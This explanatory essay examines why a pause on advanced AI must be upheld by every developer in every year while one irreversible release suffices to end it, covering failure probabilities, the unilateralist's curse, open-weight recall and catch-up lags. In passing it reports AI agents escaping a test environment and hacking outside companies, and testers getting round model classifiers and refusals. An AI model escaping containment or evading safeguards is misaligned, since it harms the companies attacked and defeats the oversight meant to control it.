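# Why holding back AI must be renewed while building it need succeed only once

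## What does it mean that restraint must be renewed and development happens once?

To keep a ban on the most advanced AI for ten years, a legislature must choose in every session not to repeal it. A developer that publishes an advanced AI model on the internet makes only one decision, because neither the developer nor a legislature can later get every copy back. This difference is one reason people who study proposals to slow AI down expect such measures to be fragile.

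In this example, the developer publishes a file of numbers. A modern AI model is a very large network of simple calculations, and its numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The developer starts with random weights and has computers adjust them repeatedly, using enormous amounts of text and other data, until the outputs are good. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The largest models need so much that only organisations with big data centres full of specialised chips can supply it. Copying the finished weights, by contrast, costs almost nothing. In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's weights so that anyone can copy, run and modify the model.

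### The terms

An actor shows restraint when it does not take a step in AI development that it could take. A country that lacks the chips or engineers to train a leading model is not showing restraint when it doesn't train one. A pause is a halt to AI development above some level, intended to end on a set date or when some condition is met. *AI breakout time*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists several ways to set that level: a freeze at the current frontier, a threshold of dangerous capability, and a cap on the chips that any one organisation may hold. A moratorium is a pause set out in a law, treaty or declared policy. A company that postpones a training run for a year without announcing it has shown restraint, but its decision is not a moratorium.

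Whether a moratorium needs a vote to survive depends on how legislators wrote it. A standing rule stays in force until someone repeals it or withdraws from it, while a rule with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it. Over the ten years in the opening example, opponents of a standing ban would have to assemble a majority once to end it, whereas supporters of a ban with a one-year sunset clause would have to assemble one every year to save it. Restraint "must be renewed" in both cases, because a legislature can ordinarily repeal what an earlier one passed, and leaving a law alone is still a decision that could have gone the other way.

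An irreversible step is an act, such as publishing a model's weights, whose effects nobody can fully undo later. People have disagreed before about what counts as irreversible. In *Reflections on Irreversibility*, Fisher (2000) recalls that he and his fellow economist John Krutilla proposed in the 1970s that decisions about wild land should take irreversibility into account. Some colleagues replied that everything is irreversible, because time does not run backwards. Others replied that nothing is, because enough engineering can restore a landscape, and people will find substitutes for whatever it cannot restore.

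Fisher and Krutilla answered with the case of a dam. Removing the wall does not bring back the valley, because waterlogged banks slide as the reservoir drains and sediment has built up on the floor. Even a skilful restoration may not satisfy people who value the place for being authentic. Fisher concedes that burning a deposit of coal is also irreversible in a sense, but other deposits and fuels can do the same job. The test is therefore whether anyone can restore the earlier state or supply a good enough substitute. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the previous situation, or if whatever can be done is not enough. On this reading, one has to judge each effect separately. For example, a developer can take a model down from its own website in a minute but cannot remove the copies that strangers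 have already saved.

"Development happens once" is also shorthand and is not literally true, because a developer makes many decisions before it has any weights to publish, and many of its attempts fail. But after a failed attempt, the developer can try again next year, and the world is no closer to a permanent ban. If restraint fails for a year and somebody takes an irreversible step in that time, there is no comparable second chance. This asymmetry in the consequences of failure would remain even if building an advanced model took more meetings, money and votes than banning one.

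### Every actor and every period

People often conflate two claims about restraint. The first is that every capable developer must hold back, because if nine of ten stop and the tenth carries on, the advance still comes. The second is that they must hold back in every period, because if all ten stop for nine years and one resumes in the tenth year, the advance still comes, only later. Both claims can be shown on a grid with a row for each developer and a column for each year. Ten developers and ten years make a hundred squares, and a pause holds only if restraint holds in all of them. The claim about actors concerns the squares in a single column, while the claim about periods concerns those in a single row.

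Most discussion of an international pause is about whether rivals can trust each other at a single moment. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* is typical. It asks whether Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead. Each government has to slow down today even though its rival may already have decided not to. This problem may be easier than it looks. In his 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that two rivals who both fear extinction may each prefer to hold back as long as the other does. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic, but the essay gives only his own views.

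Even if rivals agree to hold back AI this year, they must do so again next year, perhaps with a different president, a weaker economy or a new discovery. Restraint can also fail without a rival. If a single country controlled every advanced chip in the world, its ban would face no foreign competition, but it would still have to survive each election.

Carlsmith doubts that a pause could last for decades, partly because a large number of actors could develop AI unsafely and partly because parties might pull out of an agreement after a change of political leadership. The first risk grows with the number of actors, and the second with the length of the pause. He also cites the difficulty of verifying that nobody is researching better algorithms. This problem grows with both, because a hidden project can start anywhere and has more time to succeed during a longer pause. He is more hopeful about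 a pause of a few years. He thinks a large coalition that controlled computing hardware could be reasonably confident for that long that nobody was building the most dangerous systems.

Restraint requires every capable developer to hold back and to keep holding back, and each requirement makes the other harder to meet. Each new developer that becomes capable adds another chance of failure in every remaining year, and the number of capable developers tends to grow over time because better algorithms lower the amount of compute that a given capability needs. The effect is easiest to see in what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", where a developer that is ahead of its competitors slows down by itself and spends the time on safety. It doesn't need the others to agree, but it can wait only until they catch up, which may not be long if everyone has been racing.

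Restraint does not have to be renewed on a yearly schedule. Carlsmith would prefer a system that applies restraint again at each new level of capability, with a fresh judgement about whether the next step is safe enough to allow. Renewals would then follow technical progress, and could come more often than elections. He warns against picturing a single pause in which researchers solve the safety problem, after which the race resumes as before.

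### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea that restraint must be renewed is older than the debate about AI, and conservationists have often expressed it. David Brower once said that no environmental victories are permanent, according to High Country News' *Power politics, conservation style*, which gives no date or occasion for the remark. Brower was the first executive director of the Sierra Club, an American conservation organisation. In the 1960s he led the campaign against two federal dams in the Grand Canyon, as his former assistant Tom Turner recounts in *An Archdruid’s Exit*. The wilderness group CalUWild reprints a similar statement, that conservation "must be fought for unceasingly to protect earlier victories". Local groups still make the same point. The Association to Preserve Cape Cod's *Don’t sleep too soundly*, which opposes a plan to dispose of contaminated wastewater in Cape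 Cod Bay and talk of selling public land, tells supporters that people who protect nature "can never rest".

The Grand Canyon also illustrates that defeats last. In Fisher's account, opponents of damming the canyon feared the permanent loss of two billion years of natural history recorded in its walls. A dam would put that record under water, but blocking it would not stop a later government from building one.

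Some victories are more durable than others, however. High Country News describes wilderness designation, which then covered 756 areas and 109 million acres, as the most permanent victory available to American conservationists. It contrasts this with a rule that the Clinton administration completed in its last hours to keep roads out of nearly 60 million acres of national forest. Lawsuits followed, and the magazine thought the conservationists might lose. Both measures restrained development without needing a vote every year, but the roads rule was far easier to attack. Brower's remark is true of both only in the weak sense that somebody could in principle undo either.

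Economists have since found the same imbalance in a formal model. Kane (2023) writes in *The conservation multiplier*, an article on the work of Stanford economist Bård Harstad, that those who want to exploit a forest or an oil field "only have to win their fight once", while conservationists have to keep persuading one government after another.

The best-known wording of this idea comes from a 1984 statement by the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On 12 October that year, the IRA bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton during the Conservative Party's annual conference, killing five people. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher escaped unhurt. The IRA's statement claiming the attack, as the Irish republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016) printed it, included the line "we only have to be lucky once – you will have to be lucky always". *IRA bombs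 British Cabinet in Brighton*, an article by Art Mac Eoin in the same paper, gives the same words.

The IRA's version adds chance to the conservationists' picture. A lobby has to persuade somebody, but a bomber who keeps trying may succeed through luck alone, even if the defenders are competent and never relent. The case also shows that one success is decisive only if it irreversibly settles what is at stake. Killing Thatcher would have been irreversible, but it would not by itself have taken Britain out of Northern Ireland, because another prime minister would have taken office. In a study of the attack's effects, McIntyre (2024) argues that it united British politicians.

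### Three premises

The argument that restraint is at a disadvantage with AI rests on three premises: building it is irreversible, restraint can fail in each period, and maintaining restraint takes effort or sacrifice each time.

The argument depends most on irreversibility. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, another LessWrong post, states this premise in its strongest form. It calls superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, an absorbing state, which is a term from probability theory for a state that cannot be left once entered. The post argues that the first actor to reach superintelligence could control everyone else, or could at least improve so fast that the rest would give up. A commenter replied that the winner might be the AI itself, in which case the actor who broke the pause would lose along with everybody else. That would give actors little reason to break the pause, but the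 step would still be irreversible. Anyone who thinks that society can adapt to a released model, or build defences against it, disputes the premise itself and can regard a lapse in restraint as recoverable.

The hazard is the chance that restraint fails in a given period, if it has held until then. For restraint to have any chance of lasting forever, the hazards of all future periods must add up to a finite sum, so they must shrink towards zero quickly enough. The LessWrong post argues that they won't, because computing power is growing and more actors are joining the race. That is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but a weaker one to a pause, which needs to last only until its purpose is met. The same commenter described that purpose as improving the odds that humans come out well once somebody builds powerful AI. If the odds improve enough in eight years, the hazard in the ninth no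 longer matters much.

Each year of restraint means another year without the benefits of AI. In Carlsmith's rough calculation, about 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year, and the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI is about 0.1 per cent. Assuming safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts the survival of civilisation or the lives of present people. Carlsmith thinks that safety research could reduce the risk by that much each year for some years, though maybe not for decades. People have to repeat the calculation every year in light of that year's progress, and the deaths that occur during the delay are irreversible too.

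## How do small chances of failure add up over years and actors?

A twenty-year pause by ten developers can fail on 200 occasions, one for each developer in each year. Suppose that each developer has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the pause in any given year, regardless of what the others do and of what happened earlier. Each then has a 0.99 probability of keeping to the pause for a year. Independent probabilities multiply, so the probability that all ten keep to it for one year is 0.99 to the power of 10, or about 90 per cent. The probability that all ten keep to it for twenty years is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent.

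In general, if each of N actors breaks restraint with independent probability p in each period, the probability S that restraint survives T periods is

S = (1 − p)^(N × T)

Adding actors raises the risk as much as adding years: twenty developers pausing for ten years have the same chance of at least one failure as ten pausing for twenty, or one pausing for two hundred. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many people have the means to end it. By his rule of thumb, failure becomes more likely than not after about 0.7/(N × p) years. For ten developers, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing per year, that is about seven years, and the chance of failure passes 5 per cent after about six months.

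Nobody has measured p for AI developers, and the 1 per cent is only an illustration. There is more evidence for N, the number of actors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division as the developers with the most computing power in 2025 and 2026. An Epoch AI list from about mid-2025 has 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and they come from twelve developers. The twenty-year pause in the example has a 37 per cent chance of surviving with five actors and a 9 per cent chance with twelve. If there were ten capable developers at the start and one more each year, the chance would fall to 2 per cent.

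Developers also differ in how likely they are to break a pause. Sotos points out that, for the same average risk, a pause is less likely to last when the risk is spread unevenly. If ten developers each had a 1 per cent chance of breaking the pause each year, it would have a 13 per cent chance of lasting twenty years. If one had a 10 per cent chance and the other nine had none, that would fall to 12 per cent. The difference is small here, but a single developer that is certain to break the pause ends it at once, however reliable the others are.

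Uncertainty about p, by contrast, makes the pause more likely to survive. Suppose all ten developers have the same yearly chance of breaking restraint, and it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent, but the pause has an 82 per cent chance of surviving twenty years at the lower rate and a 2 per cent chance at the higher one, so the overall probability is 42 per cent. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, which covers how people and animals decide whether to wait for a reward, gives a general result due to Sozou: averaging over the possible values of an uncertain constant hazard produces a roughly hyperbolic decline instead of an exponential one. The effective hazard falls over time because continued survival is evidence that the hazard is low. If the pause did last twenty years, an observer who began with even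 odds should be 97 per cent confident that the yearly chance was 0.1 per cent.

### Falling hazards and pauses that end

If p is constant and above zero, S shrinks towards zero over the years. In *Nuclear War*, the cryptographer Hellman made this point by comparing nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette. With 600 chambers in the revolver instead of six, the player can expect to live a hundred times as long, but he still dies if he keeps playing. In a later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman put the risk of deterrence failing at around 1 per cent a year, which gives a child born today worse than even odds of living a full life without a nuclear war.

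The same multiplication explains why restraint can be permanent only if the yearly hazards have a finite sum. If h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on are the hazards of successive years, the probability of surviving them all is the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. For small h, the logarithm of 1 − h is close to −h, so the product stays above zero only if the hazards add up to a finite number. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) states the same condition for continuous time, where the probability of surviving forever is e raised to minus the cumulative hazard.

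Suppose each developer's 1 per cent yearly chance of failure halves every year. The chances are then 1 per cent, a half, a quarter and so on, which add up to 2 per cent. For each developer, an endless pause therefore carries about as much risk as two years at the starting rate. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, calls this equivalent number of years the "years at risk". Ten developers with two years at risk each have 20 occasions for failure instead of 200, so the chance that none of them fails is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent.

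If the risk of nuclear war halves every year, the total risk stays bounded even though the yearly risk never reaches zero. People who argue that nuclear war is inevitable sometimes miss this bound and point out only that the risk never reaches zero, a claim relayed in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). The essay also quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, that if the chance of war is 1 per cent this year and falls by a fifth each year, the chance for all time is 5 per cent. Another of the essay's figures is too high. It says that a 1 per cent chance per forty years grows to 99 per cent over 8,000 years, but 8,000 years contain 200 such periods, so the correct figure is 87 per cent, the same as for ten developers over twenty years.

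The table gives the probability that restraint by ten developers survives, when each one's yearly hazard starts at 1 per cent.

| Each developer's hazard | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 61% | 37% | 13% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Falls by a fifth each year | 71% | 64% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Halves each year | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% … | 80% | 75% | 70% | 64% | 0% |

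In the last row the hazard falls towards zero, but too slowly for its sum to be finite, so restraint is certain to fail eventually. For more than eighty years, though, restraint is more likely to survive under this pattern than under Garwin's, which gives it some chance of lasting forever. Only the hazards before the end date count for a temporary pause, but even a short pause needs very reliable actors. For ten developers to have a 90 per cent chance of keeping a ten-year pause, p would have to be about 0.1 per cent.

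Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the condition to argue against slowing technology down. In their basic model, the yearly chance of a catastrophe depends on how advanced technology is, so a world that stops at a dangerous level faces the same risk every year until disaster comes. That would count against a permanent freeze even if every actor kept to it. But they also consider risk that comes from developing something new, and in that case stopping can help, because the world never takes the most dangerous steps. Irreversible steps in AI fit that case better, since much of the danger comes from taking them at all.

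### The most optimistic actor decides

Rivalry gives actors one reason to break restraint, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that restraint can fail even if every actor wants only what is best for everyone. When any member of a group can take a step alone, and each relies on its own estimate of the step's value, the member with the highest estimate decides for all. A larger group is more likely to include someone whose estimate is badly wrong. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's worth.

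In their model, each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the true value of releasing an AI model is −1, so the release would do harm. An actor goes ahead only if its error is greater than 1, which has a 16 per cent chance of happening. The chance that at least one actor releases the model rises to about 50 per cent with four actors, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten, even though no actor is biased and their average estimate tends to be right. These figures come from the survival formula for a single period, with p equal to 0.16.

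The model doesn't show that the step is harmful. If its true value is positive, the curse does no damage, because somebody is likely to see that and act. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress seems to have come from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have voted down, although they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures.

Repeated decisions can make the unilateralist's curse much worse. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an enormously powerful chain reaction. He decided to tell no one, and other scientists may well have done the same. When war broke out, he reconsidered because Germany might be working on a bomb, and he started the British atomic project by confiding in colleagues. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.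 He had changed his mind within a year, and his earlier decision to stay silent offered no protection once he did.

How much the chance of failure grows over time depends on where the errors come from. If five actors in the model form completely fresh estimates every year, the chance that at least one has made the mistake grows from 58 per cent in the first year to 82 in the second and 93 in the third. If each actor instead keeps the same evidence and the same error, whoever held back in the first year will hold back in every later year, and the chance stays at 58 per cent. AI developers are presumably somewhere in between, because they carry over much of what they believed last year but also get new results and sometimes new chief executives.

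Sharing judgements helps more than anything else in the model. If the five actors pool their estimates and act on the average, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 58 to about 1 per cent. A majority vote brings it down to 3 per cent. Even actors who cannot communicate can do better if each reasons that its own estimate matters only when it is the highest. Under Bostrom and colleagues' assumptions, each of four actors should then go ahead only if its estimate is above 1, and the chance of a mistake drops from 50 to about 9 per cent. The researchers warn, however, that people often still disagree after sharing all their evidence, and that an actor might vote while intending to ignore the result.

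The curse has a counterpart when a plan needs everyone's consent, because one pessimist can then block something worthwhile. An agreement to pause faces both problems. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a paper on how parties negotiate binding agreements, notes that sovereign parties must all sign to form an agreement, but any one of them can usually withdraw. The government most optimistic about AI could therefore prevent a pause by refusing to sign, or sign and later withdraw.

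### Failures with a common cause

The formula also assumes that actors fail independently, which they plainly would not, because one event can change many minds at once. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the company paused model training and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might have to pace development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. An incident like the escape could lower every developer's hazard for a while. But the second article also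 describes the gains made by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a few days earlier.

If each actor's own hazard stays the same, a pause is more likely to last when failures are correlated, because it needs every actor to hold. In the extreme case, the ten developers either all break restraint together or none do. Their 1 per cent chances then overlap completely, and the pause has an 82 per cent chance of surviving twenty years instead of 13 per cent. The usual advice for backups is the reverse, to make failures independent, because one surviving copy is enough. Eubanks gives the example of somebody who stores data on many hard drives, all of which a single comet could destroy.

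A shared bottleneck can produce this kind of overlap. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. If those companies refused to host large training runs, both developers would find it hard to break a pause. A treaty could work in a similar way. Suppose it cuts each of the ten developers' yearly chance of breaking the pause to 0.1 per cent, but has a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year, in which case everyone resumes. The pause then has about a 45 per cent chance of lasting twenty years. That is much safer than having no treaty, even though the treaty is three times as likely to fail in a given year as any one developer was without it.

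Common causes do harm when they raise everyone's risk at once. The war that changed Rotblat's mind could have changed the minds of other physicists keeping the same secret. Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10 per cent of the risk of nuclear war in 66 years of deterrence, though it made up only 0.13 per cent of the time. An average risk of 1 per cent a year could similarly combine long quiet stretches with a few weeks in which a pause was close to collapse. One year's events also affect the next year's odds. The Strategist notes that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had come so close in 1962.

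### Attempts and successes

Sotos assumes that every attempt succeeds and leaves out near misses. An actor that breaks restraint on AI still has to obtain chips, train a model and get far enough before anyone stops it. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* therefore separates the chance that a rival secretly defects from the chance that its defection succeeds, and argues that nobody can show either to be zero.

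The chance p that a developer takes an irreversible step in a given year is the chance that it makes an attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If each of ten developers has a 1 per cent chance of making an attempt each year, we should expect about two attempts in twenty years. If only a quarter of attempts succeed, p is 0.25 per cent, and the chance of getting through the twenty years without a success is 61 per cent. This holds only if the other developers keep to the pause after a failed attempt. If they resume development instead, even a failed attempt ends the pause, and the chance that the pause lasts twenty years is again 13 per cent, although there may still be time to restore it before anyone takes an irreversible step.

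Near misses also provide evidence about a hazard before the worst has happened. Hellman's example is the Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a piece of a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Its tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a tank. Before the crash, anyone who counted only fatal accidents would have put the risk at zero. An inspector who ignored failed attempts to breach an AI pause would likewise underestimate the risk of a successful one.

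## Can a breakthrough or a release of model weights be undone?

Suppose a company breaks a pause, trains a stronger model and starts selling access to it. To restore the earlier situation, a government would have to deal with the service, the weights, the chips, the people who did the work and the ideas they used. Some of these would be far easier to deal with than others.

A closed model's service is the easiest to undo. The developer keeps the weights private and runs the model on computers it controls, so it can stop answering customers' requests. It can also delete the weights, as some proposals for a pause would require, though copies would remain if anyone had stolen or leaked them. The developer could train the model again, but would have to pay for the computing a second time.

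Chips are physical objects that a government can seize, and a large data centre full of them is hard to hide. Removing a country's ability to make more is much harder. Within a year after the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips for China, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing chips that the controls were meant to block, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs.

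A government can forbid engineers to work on advanced AI, but it cannot remove what they know. It can only wait for them to forget or retire. A technique that one team has kept secret may disappear if the team breaks up, but a published technique can outlast the people who invented it. To suppress it, the government would have to find every copy and silence every reader. Even then, somebody else could think of it independently, as other physicists may have done with Rotblat's idea of a chain reaction.

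### Switching off a service

In June 2026, the US government got Anthropic to withdraw its best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within hours. Anthropic had released them on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

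Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the classifiers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. The officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company was given 90 minutes to do so in a 1 p.m. call.

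The formal order came at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an export control that barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its older ones running. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

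The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), notes that the government never published the order or stated its legal basis. The order worked because a single company controlled every copy of the models and chose to comply.

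Anthropic argued that the order did very little to keep these capabilities from anyone. In its tests, the older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of them, and every model tested could do that too. Fortune (2026) reports that officials still thought the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the bypass. Its comparison may also overstate the weaker models' abilities, since recognising a flaw in code that somebody has already picked out is easier than finding it unaided in a large program.

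The government's order withdrew a service that, if Anthropic was right, already had close substitutes. Even if Anthropic was wrong, it kept the weights, the engineers and their methods, so it could bring Fable 5 back a day after the controls ended. The order also could not retrieve the answers that customers had saved while the model was available.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

On 16 June, four days after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2, LatestLY reports. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at the time, though it was well behind the best closed American ones. If officials had found something alarming in it a week later, Z.ai could have closed its own service and deleted its own files, but the copies on other people's computers would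 have kept working.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor its use, limit requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke access and shut the model down. The developer loses these powers over each downloaded copy, and whoever has the copy can also remove the safeguards. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused to carry out hacking tasks, but testers got round this by asking again a few times.

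A recall would have to reach every copy, because any surviving copy could be used to make more. Copies are also easy to hide. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up about 1.5 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. The survival formula for a pause applies here too, but now it counts against the government. If there are 1,000 copies and the authorities have a 99 per cent chance of finding and deleting each one, independently of the others, their chance of deleting them all is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

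No government or developer seems to have successfully recalled an open-weight model. The nearest thing to an attempt is the removal of a model from Hugging Face, the main website where developers share weights. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site took down one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July the site had been hosting more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, and many were still there in November.

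Developers can try to make copies traceable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes watermarks, which mark a model's output, and fingerprints, which help an investigator identify which model a modified version came from. Both are harder to maintain once other people have the weights. They might help establish who made a dangerous version, but they don't delete it.

Some users want open weights because nobody can withdraw them. AISI counts it as a benefit that they give people a dependable base that the provider cannot change or discontinue. A hospital or software company that had built its work around Fable 5 would have lost access to the model overnight in June, whereas one that had downloaded GLM-5.2 could have kept using it whatever Washington or Z.ai decided. This protects users if a government arbitrarily orders a model withdrawn, but it also lets attackers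 keep using a model when such an order is justified.

A developer cannot reverse a release, so it has to do its safety checks first. In August 2026, Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to create working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

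GLM-5.3 also shows how a release can have larger effects later. According to the *GLM-5.3* model page, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from further training. It more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting vulnerabilities. Z.ai used its own methods and computers, but anyone with good enough methods and enough computing power can try something similar with published weights. A safety test before release can therefore miss abilities that others add later.

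### How long before others catch up?

Even if a developer keeps its weights private, others may soon publish the weights of a model that can do the same things. To measure this delay, researchers take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests, find the first closed model that scored as well, and count the time between the two releases.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models released since January were on average four months behind the best closed ones on its index of general capability, up from its estimate of three months in October 2025. The lag seems to be longer for cyber capabilities. AISI put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and in October Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

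These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and their models then do better on the test than in ordinary use.

A four-month lag also doesn't mean that open models will match today's best closed model in four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index that combines several difficult tests, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5 was already at 60, and the lag doesn't show how long open models will take to get from 51 to 60. AISI made a similar point about two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April had produced some of the largest jumps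 in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.3 had apparently not caught up with them in August, because it matched closed models from six or seven months before its launch, in early 2026.

One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions and saves its answers, including any reasoning it displays. It then adjusts the student's weights so that the student gives those answers a higher probability. Training reduces the sum of −log p over the words of the teacher's answers, where p is the probability the student assigned to each word when predicting it. A word assigned a probability of 1 per cent adds about 4.6 to the sum, and a word assigned 90 per cent adds about 0.1.

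A developer can train a student model on a teacher model's answers without access to the teacher's weights, so a company can keep its weights perfectly secure and still give away some of the model's abilities. This process, called distillation, is cheaper than discovering the same abilities from scratch because the student only has to imitate good answers the teacher has already found. But the student must be a capable model to begin with, and it learns only from the answers the developer collects. A company can make distillation harder by hiding the teacher's reasoning or blocking suspicious accounts. If it never offers the model to outsiders, they have no answers to collect.

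Epoch AI says that Chinese and open-model companies might compete with the leaders through distillation and talent. Neither guarantees that the lag will stay short. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that the race will depend on who can afford to keep following. It also predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will be the first to have trouble raising money, and that the effect on their models will appear three to nine months later.

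The lag limits how long a government enforcing a pause can contain an advance by controlling one company. If the leading developer breaks the pause and the authorities close its service after a year, somebody else may already have published weights that are as good. But all of these measurements come from a period when the followers were developing as fast as they could. They will keep getting closer if the pause binds only the leader, but they may not catch up at all if it binds them too.

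### Could AI be uninvented?

In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that people could lose some of their ability to build nuclear weapons, the most common example of a technology that people supposedly cannot unlearn how to make. They distinguished explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. Somebody can write down explicit knowledge, such as a recipe, and send it to a stranger. People acquire tacit knowledge, such as knowing when dough feels right, by practice and pass it on mostly by working together. If building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, and designers stop building bombs for long enough, some of the ability to build them will disappear even though the documents survive.

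Their evidence included the first bomb project. In The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The hard part was supposed to be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. A country that started again after a long break would have the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible, but it would have to relearn much of this work. An "uninvented" bomb could therefore still be rebuilt, but slowly and at high cost.

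In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, the political scientist Ritchie (2023) treats a nuclear weapons complex as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. Governments that want to make disarmament harder to reverse can take the whole system apart and let the tacit knowledge fade. On this view, restraint can have lasting effects, because each year in which nobody practises a skill makes it a little harder to resume.

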